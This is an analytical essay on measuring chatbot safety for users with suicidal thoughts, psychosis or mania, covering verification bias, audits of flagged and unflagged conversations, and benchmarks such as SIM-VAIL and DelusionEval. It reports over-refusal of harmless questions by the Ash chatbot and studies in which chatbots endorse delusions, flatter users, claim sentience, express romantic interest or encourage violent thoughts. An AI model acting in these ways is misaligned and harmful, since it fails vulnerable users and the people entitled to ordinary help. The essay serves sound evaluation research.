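According to its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still selects difficult test cases, using challenging requests from production traffic and from people who deliberately try to make the model fail. GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests. It also improved on high-severity cases in which the danger emerges from context rather than an explicit request. These resemble the concealed cases that matter most for severely ill users. If OpenAI drew the production requests from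 the predecessor's failures, the comparison would again favor the newer model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes mental health tests with "adversarial user simulations", and by October OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had added a test called MentalHealthBench. A simulated user who adapts to the model's replies could reduce the bias toward newer models, because it would probe for each model's own weaknesses instead of reusing an earlier model's failures. Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

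However, adversarial users may differ from ill ones. Anthropic says that in its longer test conversations generally, a simulated user gradually tries to steer the model toward a harmful outcome. Some people in a suicidal crisis push for dangerous information, but a person in a manic episode may just want help with an exciting plan, and a person with a delusion may sincerely ask whether it is true. A test of users trying to defeat the safeguards would include few people like these last two, even if every case were severe.

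## Failures in live traffic when only flagged conversations are checked

Simulated users may not behave like ill ones, so it makes sense to look for failures in production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a deployed chatbot. Nobody can read all of these conversations, but a company can run a classifier, a program that scores each one for signs of danger, and have people review mainly those it flags. This causes the verification bias described in the first section. If a severely ill user conceals the danger, both the classifier and the reviewers may miss it, and any failure by the chatbot in that conversation then goes uncounted.

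### A cancer test with unchecked negatives

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical group of 500 patients whom doctors screen for cancer with an imaging test. The reference standard is a biopsy. Doctors strongly recommend a biopsy after an abnormal image, and a few patients with normal images also have one.

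| Image | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers expected if all had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the test detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal image had a biopsy. If unbiopsied patients had cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same test result, the whole group had about 117 cancers and the test detected 57% of them. The same assumption raises specificity from 58% to 91%, because most of the people the test correctly cleared never had a biopsy.

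Real studies show similar shifts. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reanalyzed a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy, and the correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 79% to 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 45%). In a study of liver scans, where 344 of 650 patients had the reference test, the correction lowered it only from 90% to 84%.

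Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies.

### Begg and Greenes's correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the rate of disease among the checked patients with each test result and applies it to everyone with that result:

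corrected sensitivity = A / (A + B)

A = all positive results × share diseased among the checked positives

B = all negative results × share diseased among the checked negatives

In the imaging example, A is 100 × 50/75, or 67, and B is 400 × 5/40, or 50.

The correction assumes that ill and healthy patients with the same test result and other recorded facts are equally likely to be checked. If doctors also order biopsies because of symptoms they have recorded, for example, researchers can do the calculation separately for patients with and without those symptoms. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes this version of the correction for breast cancer, with imaging and clinical findings as the recorded facts.

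The correction fails if the reason for checking is unrecorded. Suppose doctors biopsied the 40 patients with normal images because they felt a lump, but did not record it. Those patients would have more cancer than the other 360. If only 2% of the 360 had cancer, the true sensitivity would be about 85%, and the "corrected" 57% would be further from the truth than the original 91%. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out that researchers cannot use the data to test the assumption that no such unrecorded reason exists, because the information they would need is missing. They can only calculate how much the answer would change under different guesses.

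Small numbers cause a separate problem even when the assumption holds. If there had been four cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsied patients with normal images, the corrected sensitivity would have been 63% instead of 57%. With two cancers it would have been 77%, with one 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study checked 122 of 435 women, found no missed cases, and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

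Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies with 5,000 patients, of whom about 10% were checked. The corrected accuracy was right on average, but it varied so much between simulations that each study was about as precise as a fully checked study of 100 patients. If nobody checks the negative results, the formula cannot be used because B has no value.

### Partial and differential verification

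All these examples involve partial verification, in which some people never get the reference standard. In differential verification, everyone gets checked, but people who test negative tend to get a different and usually weaker check.

Kohn and colleagues describe a study of whether injured adults who can fully straighten the elbow can safely go without an x-ray. All 647 patients who could not straighten it had an x-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an x-ray, which showed fractures in two. The other 253 had only a later follow-up, which found problems in three. Combining the two checks gives a fracture rate of 1.6% among these 311 patients. If the 58 were typical of the group, x-raying all 311 would have found fractures in about 3.5%, so the follow-up missed around six fractures.

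The weaker check is sometimes at least as useful as the stronger one. De Groot and colleagues note that examining a removed appendix under a microscope reveals even slight inflammation, but a doctor may care more about whether the patient would have recovered without surgery. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard.

A chatbot company would create the same problem if clinicians graded the flagged conversations and a judge model graded the rest. If the judge model missed concealed danger, the unflagged conversations would look safer than they were, and the classifier would appear to catch nearly every dangerous conversation.

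### Precision, recall and concealed danger

OpenAI discusses part of this problem in a footnote to its October 2025 announcement. It explains that a system must accept some false positives to achieve useful recall, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags. False positives lower its precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe.

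Suppose 100 people in a population of a million have a disease, and a test for it has 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The test would flag 99 people who are ill and about 1,000 who are healthy, so only about 9% of those flagged would be ill. A stricter threshold would remove many of the false positives, but it would also miss more real cases, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. In a chatbot's traffic, these are likely to be users who show few signs of danger.

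OpenAI gives no figure for precision or recall. A company can measure precision by reviewing only the flagged conversations. Recall also depends on the unsafe conversations that the classifier missed, so measuring it requires checking unflagged conversations too.

By the formula in the first section, missing these conversations biases the estimate of the chatbot's failure rate only if the chatbot responds differently to flagged and unflagged users in danger. It may well respond differently, because it reads the same messages as the classifier and may miss the same signs. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce found models still poor at detecting distress that users do not state openly.

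### Auditing the unflagged conversations

In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, and a classifier flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers read all 2,000 and find 1,000 severe cases, of which the chatbot answered 50, or 5%, badly. The company then audits a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers find five severe cases, and the chatbot answered two of them badly.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Severe cases found | Bad answers found | Severe cases, scaled up | Bad answers, scaled up |
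|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 2 | 499 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 1,005 | 52 | 1,499 | 250 |

Each audited conversation represents about 100 unflagged ones. Multiplying the audit's counts by 100 and adding them to the counts from flagged conversations gives roughly 1,500 severe cases and 250 bad answers, a failure rate of 17%. The classifier's recall is 67% by Begg and Greenes's formula. Adding the audit's counts without scaling them would give 52 bad answers in 1,005 severe cases, and the failure rate would still appear to be 5%.

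Begg and Greenes's assumption holds here by design, because only the flag and chance determine which conversations people check. It would not hold if the company reviewed unflagged conversations only after a complaint. Users who complain probably received worse answers than other unflagged users, so applying the failure rate in their conversations to all unflagged ones would overstate the number of failures.

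Checking only flagged conversations can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose an update reduces bad answers in flagged conversations by 65%, the reduction OpenAI reported for its own traffic, but does nothing for concealed cases. The 50 bad answers in flagged conversations fall to about 18, but the 200 hidden ones remain, so the total falls by only 13%.

#### How uncertain the 17% is

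The estimate of 200 hidden bad answers is based on two conversations. A 95% confidence interval for the average number such an audit would find is 0.24 to 7.2, which scales up to 24 to 721 hidden bad answers. The overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 38%, even ignoring uncertainty in the number of severe cases that the chatbot answered well.

If the audit had found one fewer bad answer, the estimate would have been 11%, and one more would have made it 22%. If the true number of hidden bad answers is 200, about one audit in seven will find none. The company would then estimate a failure rate of 4% and might conclude that the estimate from flagged conversations had been slightly too high.

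Sampling by the classifier's score can narrow the interval. Suppose that 160 of the 200 hidden bad answers are among the 18,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. The company reads 2,000 of those and 8,000 of the other 980,000. To estimate the total, it multiplies the number of bad answers found by 9 in the high-scoring group and by 122.5 in the low-scoring group. Reviewers can expect to find about 18 bad answers instead of two. The standard error, a measure of the typical sampling error, falls from about 141 hidden bad answers to 79. A random audit would have to cover more than 30,000 conversations to be as precise.

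This works only if the scores carry some information about concealed cases. If the 200 bad answers were spread evenly over all the unflagged conversations, the same plan would be slightly less precise than a random audit. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where reviewers would usually find nothing. Users who give the classifier nothing to detect fall into this group, so they are still the hardest to count. Even if reviewers found no bad answers in 8,000 of the group's conversations, the rule of three would allow for up to about 370 in the whole group.

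### Slingshot's audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the other two are at Northwestern University and New York University. The company therefore had an interest in the result, but the paper describes its procedure in enough detail for readers to judge it.

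The paper criticizes existing safety tests because most use prompts with no known relation to what users write. It also says most use no more than a few hundred prompts and repeat them too few times to reveal rare failures. A test of 300 responses has about a 74% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses.

Repeating the same prompts solves only part of this problem. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash and three GPT models each of McBain and colleagues' 30 questions about suicide 100 times. GPT-5.1 answered the very-high-risk questions directly 14% of the time, but nearly all of those answers were to one question, which it answered directly 81 times. Ash almost never answered the very-high-risk questions directly, but it also answered the very-low-risk ones directly only 5% of the time, while the GPT models always did. A test that counts only dangerous answers would miss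 this over-refusal.

#### Who checked what

For the audit, Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier can display a banner with them. A judge model screened each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

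| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings in which the judge had to find risk | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already flagged by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Risk confirmed, no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user mentioned self-harm only through an abbreviation in the last message. In another conversation, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but did not name a crisis service. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering crisis resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had passed.

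Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by all 20,000 conversations to get 0.015%, and by the 800 that the judge flagged to get 0.38%. Both figures understate the failure rate for users at risk, because most of the 20,000 conversations showed no sign of risk and the psychologists found none in 264 of the 800. In the 80 conversations where the psychologists confirmed a risk that the classifier had missed, the failure rate was 3.8% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 11%). Including the 456 conversations that the classifier caught lowers the rate to 0.6%, if all 456 involved real risk.

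No psychologist checked those 456 conversations. The audit counted them as successes because the classifier had flagged them and the banner would have appeared, whatever the chatbot wrote above it. Whether users received crisis resources is a narrower measure than whether they received a good response. It is also hard to compare with the published tests, which often measured whether the chatbot gave harmful information. The low failure rate in real conversations therefore does not show that the tests exaggerate the danger.

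The audit provides some evidence against the worry that classifiers and chatbots miss the same users. Ash offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that its classifier missed. One user had described a private code of symbols and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered help. In the invented example above, by contrast, the chatbot answered 40% of the unflagged severe cases badly.

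#### The conversations nobody sampled

However, the judge model had flagged all 80 cases, and no psychologist read the roughly 19,200 conversations it had not flagged. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rate is a lower bound for this reason. They still report a false negative rate of zero out of 20,000 for suicide risk, which the audit cannot establish. If 0.1% of the unflagged conversations contained a failure, there would be about 19 failures beyond the three they found. Checking a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would have helped, although finding no failures in the sample would still have been consistent with up to about 58 among all the unflagged conversations.

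The judge's instructions make this gap more important. They describe an explicit denial of intent as a strong protective factor. The judge should usually not flag a conversation if the user denies intent, is engaged with the chatbot and is seeking help, even if the user has passive suicidal thoughts. This may avoid many false alarms. But Thomas Insel (2026), a psychiatrist and former director of NIMH, notes in *Chatbot Safety* that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. The judge may therefore miss some of the users it was most important to find.

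In September, the psychologists received conversations even if the judge flagged them in only one or two of its four readings. The stricter rule in December excluded these conversations, which probably removed more of the doubtful cases. The fall from three failures to zero is therefore not evidence that Ash improved.

The audit shows only that Ash nearly always gave crisis resources when users who had agreed to share their data showed a risk of suicide or self-harm that a judge model could recognize. Stamatis and colleagues did not examine delusions or mania, and they caution that results could differ for people in acute psychosis or mania.

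### Privacy, reviewers and outcomes outside the chat

A random audit can intrude on users' privacy. In the invented example, reviewers read 9,995 unflagged conversations that contained no severe case, and many of those users might object to a stranger reading them. Slingshot removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who had opted in. But auditing only users who consent can introduce a new bias. If people who hide suicidal thoughts are also less likely to share their data, the sample will include too few of them, and the company cannot correct for this without knowing how users who consent differ from those who don't.

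Reading about suicide and psychosis can also distress reviewers. In the example, however, half of the flagged conversations are severe, compared with one in 2,000 in the random audit. The audit therefore adds little distressing material, but it adds many uneventful conversations, and tired reviewers may miss a subtle case. A judge model could screen the audited conversations and pass on only the worrying ones. That would reduce the reviewers' workload and protect privacy, but it would recreate the gap in Slingshot's audit unless people also read a random sample of the conversations the judge cleared.

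Even if clinicians read every conversation, they would see only what the user wrote. Insel considers Slingshot's results reassuring but notes that nobody knows whether any users the system missed later harmed themselves or died. The effect of a correct response is also uncertain. In the one study Insel cites on whether people act on a referral to a crisis service, about a third said they would, but the researchers did not verify how many did.

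Following up with users after the conversation would provide a better reference standard, but a company may not know who they are, and many may not want to be contacted. If the company followed up only with flagged users, it would still be judging everyone else by the transcript. This would again be differential verification, and the users who had concealed the most would get the weaker check.

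## Tests built around psychosis and mania: SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval

Most of the tests described so far concern suicide, but two from August 2026 deal with psychosis directly. To get severe cases, SIM-VAIL simulates users with chosen conditions, while DelusionEval replays the chat logs of people who say using a chatbot harmed them.

### SIM-VAIL's 30 simulated users

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 profiles by combining each of five psychological vulnerabilities with each of six things a user might want from a chatbot. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The user may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a close companion, agree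 that symptoms are nothing serious, or admire an extreme state of mind.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and talked with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta three times per profile, for a total of 810 conversations. It was instructed to stay in character while trying to provoke a safety failure, but never to ask for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that the chatbot had failed. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk, such as reinforcing a false belief or encouraging dependence. The main results use one of these dimensions, an overall rating of "concerning behavior" on which higher scores are worse.

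The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with users who had OCD, with depression and insecure attachment in between. Their behavior also depended on what users wanted. It was worst when users glorified an extreme state, sought dependence on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky action, and best when they sought reassurance. The user's condition and aim also interacted. For example, users with OCD generally received safe responses except when they sought dependence or planned something risky.

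Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran the same six requests with a psychologically healthy simulated user. Scores were significantly lower, so the requests alone do not explain the results.

If psychosis and mania count as the most severe of the five conditions, these results suggest that severe cases are also harder for chatbots. K-Bench gave only weak evidence of this. But SIM-VAIL compares different illnesses, not mild and severe versions of the same psychotic user, and a depressed user who is giving up on self-care may be in more danger than a manic user with a business plan.

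The statistical tests also support a narrower conclusion than their tiny p-values suggest. Six profiles represent psychosis, and the researchers compared the differences between conditions with the variation between repeat runs of the same profile. The tests therefore show that these six psychosis profiles reliably drew worse responses than the six OCD profiles. Whether people with psychosis would get similar responses depends on how typical the profiles are.

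### Differences between chatbots and over time

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the variation in scores is still informative.

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 talked with a copy of itself playing the user, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded it. When GPT-5 took over both jobs, Sonnet 4.5's score rose by nearly a full point on the ten-point scale, to 1.9, which was still better than any other model's score in the main test. In a separate check, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that judges scored their own model's responses about 0.9 points lower than other judges did. The main scores avoid this problem because Opus 4.5 was not one of the nine chatbots tested,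 but it remains in the scores for individual exchanges, because Sonnet 4.5 graded those, including its own.

Those scores rose as conversations went on, and more steeply for mania and psychosis than for the other conditions. To test whether one response could change the course of a conversation, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning response in each of about 500 conversations with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's responses over the next five exchanges were also safer, by an average of about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The gain is small, but it is evidence that early mistakes contribute to later ones.

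### What an average over the profiles hides

Twelve of the 30 profiles represent users with psychosis or mania, so these users make up 40% of an overall average. That is a far larger share than they would have in a random sample, but the average can still hide how a chatbot treats them.

Suppose one chatbot scores 4 with every profile. Another scores 2 with the 18 profiles for depression, OCD and insecure attachment, and 7 with the 12 for psychosis and mania. Both average 4, although the second is much more dangerous for a psychotic user.

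xAI's models showed a similar pattern. Grok 3 and Grok 4 posed similar types and amounts of risk to the other chatbots when the user had OCD, but very different ones when the user was manic. A test with only OCD users would have missed most of that difference. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore warn that rankings can mislead unless they specify which users a model fails, what those users wanted and when the failure occurred.

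### The chat logs behind DelusionEval

DelusionEval began with *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 391,562 messages from 19 people's real conversations with chatbots. Some of these people responded to a survey the researchers advertised publicly and on a private social media site. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people emotionally harmed by AI, and some had already appeared in news stories. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were difficult to parse or showed no evidence of delusions.

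The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and a language model applied them to every message. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed some sign of sycophancy in more than 80%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

The researchers confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 of roughly 217,000 user messages, or about one in 3,100, even though one of the 19 users died by suicide. Explicit signs of suicide risk can therefore be rare even in the logs of severely ill people. Adding more such people to a test set will not necessarily capture the moments when they were in most danger, and evaluators who sample messages at random would probably miss those moments.

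### Replaying the conversations with newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the chat logs of 18 people. It uses 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, in which the researchers confirmed that the original chatbot showed at least one of 16 behaviors. Most of these behaviors are harmful, such as endorsing a delusion, but two are protective, such as discouraging self-harm. A new model receives the conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The user's next message still comes from the original log, so the new model's replies never change what the user says. Anthropic's test of real conversations about suicide also had a new model continue from an older model's replies.

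The table shows how often a selection of models exhibited three of the behaviors. Each column covers the conversations chosen for that behavior.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
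| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 19.8% | 26.2% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

Moore and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models are not consistently better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Having models reason more before answering made little difference. Some newer models did do better, though. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed delusions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed them about half as often as its predecessor. Transluce's larger evaluation, covered in the next section, also found falling rates of delusion reinforcement.

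Qwen3.5-9B would look like one of the safest models on a test that counted only harmful statements. It seldom endorsed delusions or expressed romantic interest, but it discouraged self-harm less often than any other model.

#### Why the original chatbots look so much worse

As with OpenAI's difficult conversations, choosing cases that the original chatbots handled badly gives any other model an advantage. DelusionEval allows a rough estimate of the size of this advantage, because GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies and the researchers also ran it again. In the rerun, GPT-4o's rate of delusional behavior, a group of four codes, was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original logs.

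GPT-5.4's rate was 15.6%, about 71 percentage points below the rate in the logs. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was also about 36 points below the logs. ChatGPT may have differed from the tested version in its instructions, its memory of earlier conversations or its version of GPT-4o, which could explain some of that drop. The 34.7-point gap between the two models on the test (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6) is a better measure of progress. It may still overstate progress, because the conversations overrepresent weaknesses typical of GPT-4o.

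#### What the rates count

These rates are not simple failure rates, because the judge scores a reply to every user message in the chosen stretch, including messages that may not call for the behavior in question. A model that discouraged self-harm in every reply would score 100%, but users might find it unbearable. Conversely, a high rate of positive affirmation can seem dangerous even when the replies are harmless. One reply that fully matched that code congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety, so GPT-5.4's 61.7% on it is weak evidence about the model's safety.

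The test also includes fewer people than its 12,591 messages suggest. Each person contributed between three and 99 of the selected stretches, and the ones about discouraging self-harm come from only six people. Moore and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their confidence intervals. They also repeated their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out a different person each time, and none of the comparisons changed direction.

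### The effect of a longer history

Twenty messages are a small part of a delusional episode, since delusions associated with AI often develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, 2026). Moore and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4 an extra 350 messages of the earlier conversation, and its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

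Part of that increase could come from a change in the mix of cases. The 41.1% covers only stretches with at least 350 earlier messages, while the 30.0% covers all stretches. People who had talked with a chatbot for that long may have been harder to help. After accounting for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behavior, the researchers estimated that each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount.

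Other models may react differently to longer conversations. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models with one invented delusional user, and 404 Media reported that the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on. But GPT-5.4 was among the safest models in DelusionEval and still deteriorated, so a model's overall safety doesn't reliably predict how length will affect it. Evaluators need to measure the effect for each model.

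### Simulated users or real logs

The designer of a test with simulated users decides how many cases each stratum contains, so SIM-VAIL could quickly add manic users if it had too few. DelusionEval has no separate group for mania and could add one only if enough manic people donated their chat logs. Simulated users also respond to the chatbot, so a test can show whether a good answer improves the rest of the conversation. In DelusionEval, the users' later messages come from the original log, however well the new model responds.

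Simulated users may not resemble patients. In SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine, but they saw only one exchange at a time. They judged whether they could imagine a real person writing the message, not whether a person with psychosis would write it or whether the whole conversation resembled an illness. Weilnhammer and colleagues state that the simulated users are not "digital twins" of real patients.

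SIM-VAIL may also leave out relevant kinds of patient. It defines its psychotic users by how they think and does not separate first episodes from long-standing illness. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical center involved a first episode. Someone in a first episode may have no diagnosis to mention and no experience recognizing the symptoms.

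Real logs avoid the problem of realism, but they come from people who were harmed, realized it and agreed to share their conversations. Suppose a chatbot reinforces the delusions of 50 out of 1,000 users with psychosis, and only those 50 donate their logs. Reinforcement would appear in every log, even though the true rate was 5%. Replaying the logs with a new model shows how that model responds to these 50 people, but not how it would respond to the other 950 or to all users. The logs also cannot establish that reinforcement caused the harm, because some unharmed users may have received similar replies.

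Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried a design between the two, building simulated users from the posting histories of real Reddit users. The starting material is more authentic, and the simulated users can respond to the chatbot. But a language model still has to invent how each person would talk in a long conversation, and people who post on Reddit may differ from other users.

SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval both test models through an API, a connection for software developers that bypasses the consumer product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with two versions of ChatGPT and found large differences between the API and the ordinary chat interface. A company's instructions to the model, its other safeguards and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could all change the result. Testing through an API has this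 limitation whether the users are simulated or real.

### What delusion adds to distress

A chatbot might fail psychotic users because of their delusions or because they are very distressed. Researchers can't tell which from SIM-VAIL's comparison with a healthy user, and DelusionEval has no comparison group. To separate the two effects, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated each user twice, once with distress alone and once with the same level of distress plus a delusion. They based 30 personas on 40 published cases. The delusions concerned a sentient AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual mission.

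Each conversation had 16 turns. The user began without distress, became increasingly distressed, and in the last four turns expressed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. The two versions of each persona shared the same opening turns.

Of the six models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 validated the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. In the conversations without a delusion, every model's rate was below 6%, so a test with only distressed users without delusions would not have shown this difference.

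In a safety intervention, the model directs the user to professional or social support. The three smaller models intervened less when the user was delusional, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more. These two groups are real counterparts of the hypothetical chatbots A and B in the first section. In the final, dangerous phase, the share of conversations in which OLMo-3-7B intervened at least once fell from 66% without a delusion to 22% with one. Leaving delusional users out of a test would make OLMo look safer than it is and would hide a strength of GPT-5.5. Pooled over all six models, a delusion lowered the odds of an intervention in the final phase by about 37%, which is misleading for the three models that intervened more.

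The smaller models failed even though they detected the user's distress. When Aquilina and colleagues had them assess distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in 88% to 99% of the last four turns with a delusion, and in 94% to 100% without one. K-Bench and VERA-MH found a similar gap between recognition and response. Prompting the four open models to assess distress first did not reduce how often they validated delusions, but prompting them to assess whether the user was delusional and then plan a reply did. This remedy depends on the model detecting the delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns.

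The pairs are less closely matched than the design implies, because the simulated user reacts to the chatbot and the two conversations diverge. The delusions also included no persecutory ones, such as a belief that someone is watching the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided reinforcing delusions but was more dismissive of the user's emotions, scoring 0.71 for dismissiveness on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

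### How well judge models grade responses to psychosis

All these results depend on judge models, so the earlier problem of validating judges mostly on clear cases applies here too. The agreement figures in the table use different statistics and are only roughly comparable, though 1 means perfect agreement in each.

| Study | Human raters | Agreement between humans | Agreement between judge and humans |
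|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | 27 doctors | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| DelusionEval | Research team | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Aquilina and colleagues, safety ratings | Five trained annotators | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Reese and colleagues | Two raters without clinical training | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75 |

The last row comes from Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, a study of this problem. They rewrote 16 published descriptions of patients with psychosis as first-person messages and collected replies from four models. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions about the replies, such as whether a reply validated the delusion. The best of three judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.75 for agreement with the human consensus, and a majority vote of all three scored 0.74.

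The vote's agreement was almost perfect (0.97) on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. The low figure is a serious weakness because embellishment is much of what tests of delusion reinforcement are meant to detect. The clinicians helped write the questions but did not rate the replies, so the study does not show that the judges agree with clinicians. Every message also came from a user with obvious symptoms, so the results don't cover subtle psychosis or users with unusual beliefs who are not ill.

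SIM-VAIL is the only test in the table whose human raters were all doctors, and it has the lowest agreement figures. The doctors used a ten-point scale after reading an instruction sheet, while the other studies asked simpler questions or trained their raters more closely. The other studies' higher agreement may therefore partly reflect easier questions. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study rated a third of the conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did (0.73), but had helped write the profiles.

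Another of SIM-VAIL's checks closely resembles the original study of carcinoembryonic antigen. The researchers instructed Grok 4 to write responses that deserved either the lowest or the highest risk score, and the judge typically told the two apart 98% of the time. This result does not show how the judge scores a response that is warm, mostly sensible and slightly too willing to accept the user's premise. The doctors' ratings are more informative because they covered responses at all ten score levels. However, an even spread of scores tends to produce higher correlations than a set of mostly middling responses.

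The tests use different criteria for a good response, so the same reply could pass one and fail another. Under Reese and colleagues' criteria, a reply fails if it questions the user's delusion at all, because a challenge may lead the user to search for more evidence. One of SIM-VAIL's psychosis profiles, by contrast, tests whether the chatbot gently steers the user toward re-evaluating reality.

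## Transluce's evaluation of 77 model variants

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, ran a much larger test that covers suicidal ideation, psychosis and mania. *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (31 August 2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026.

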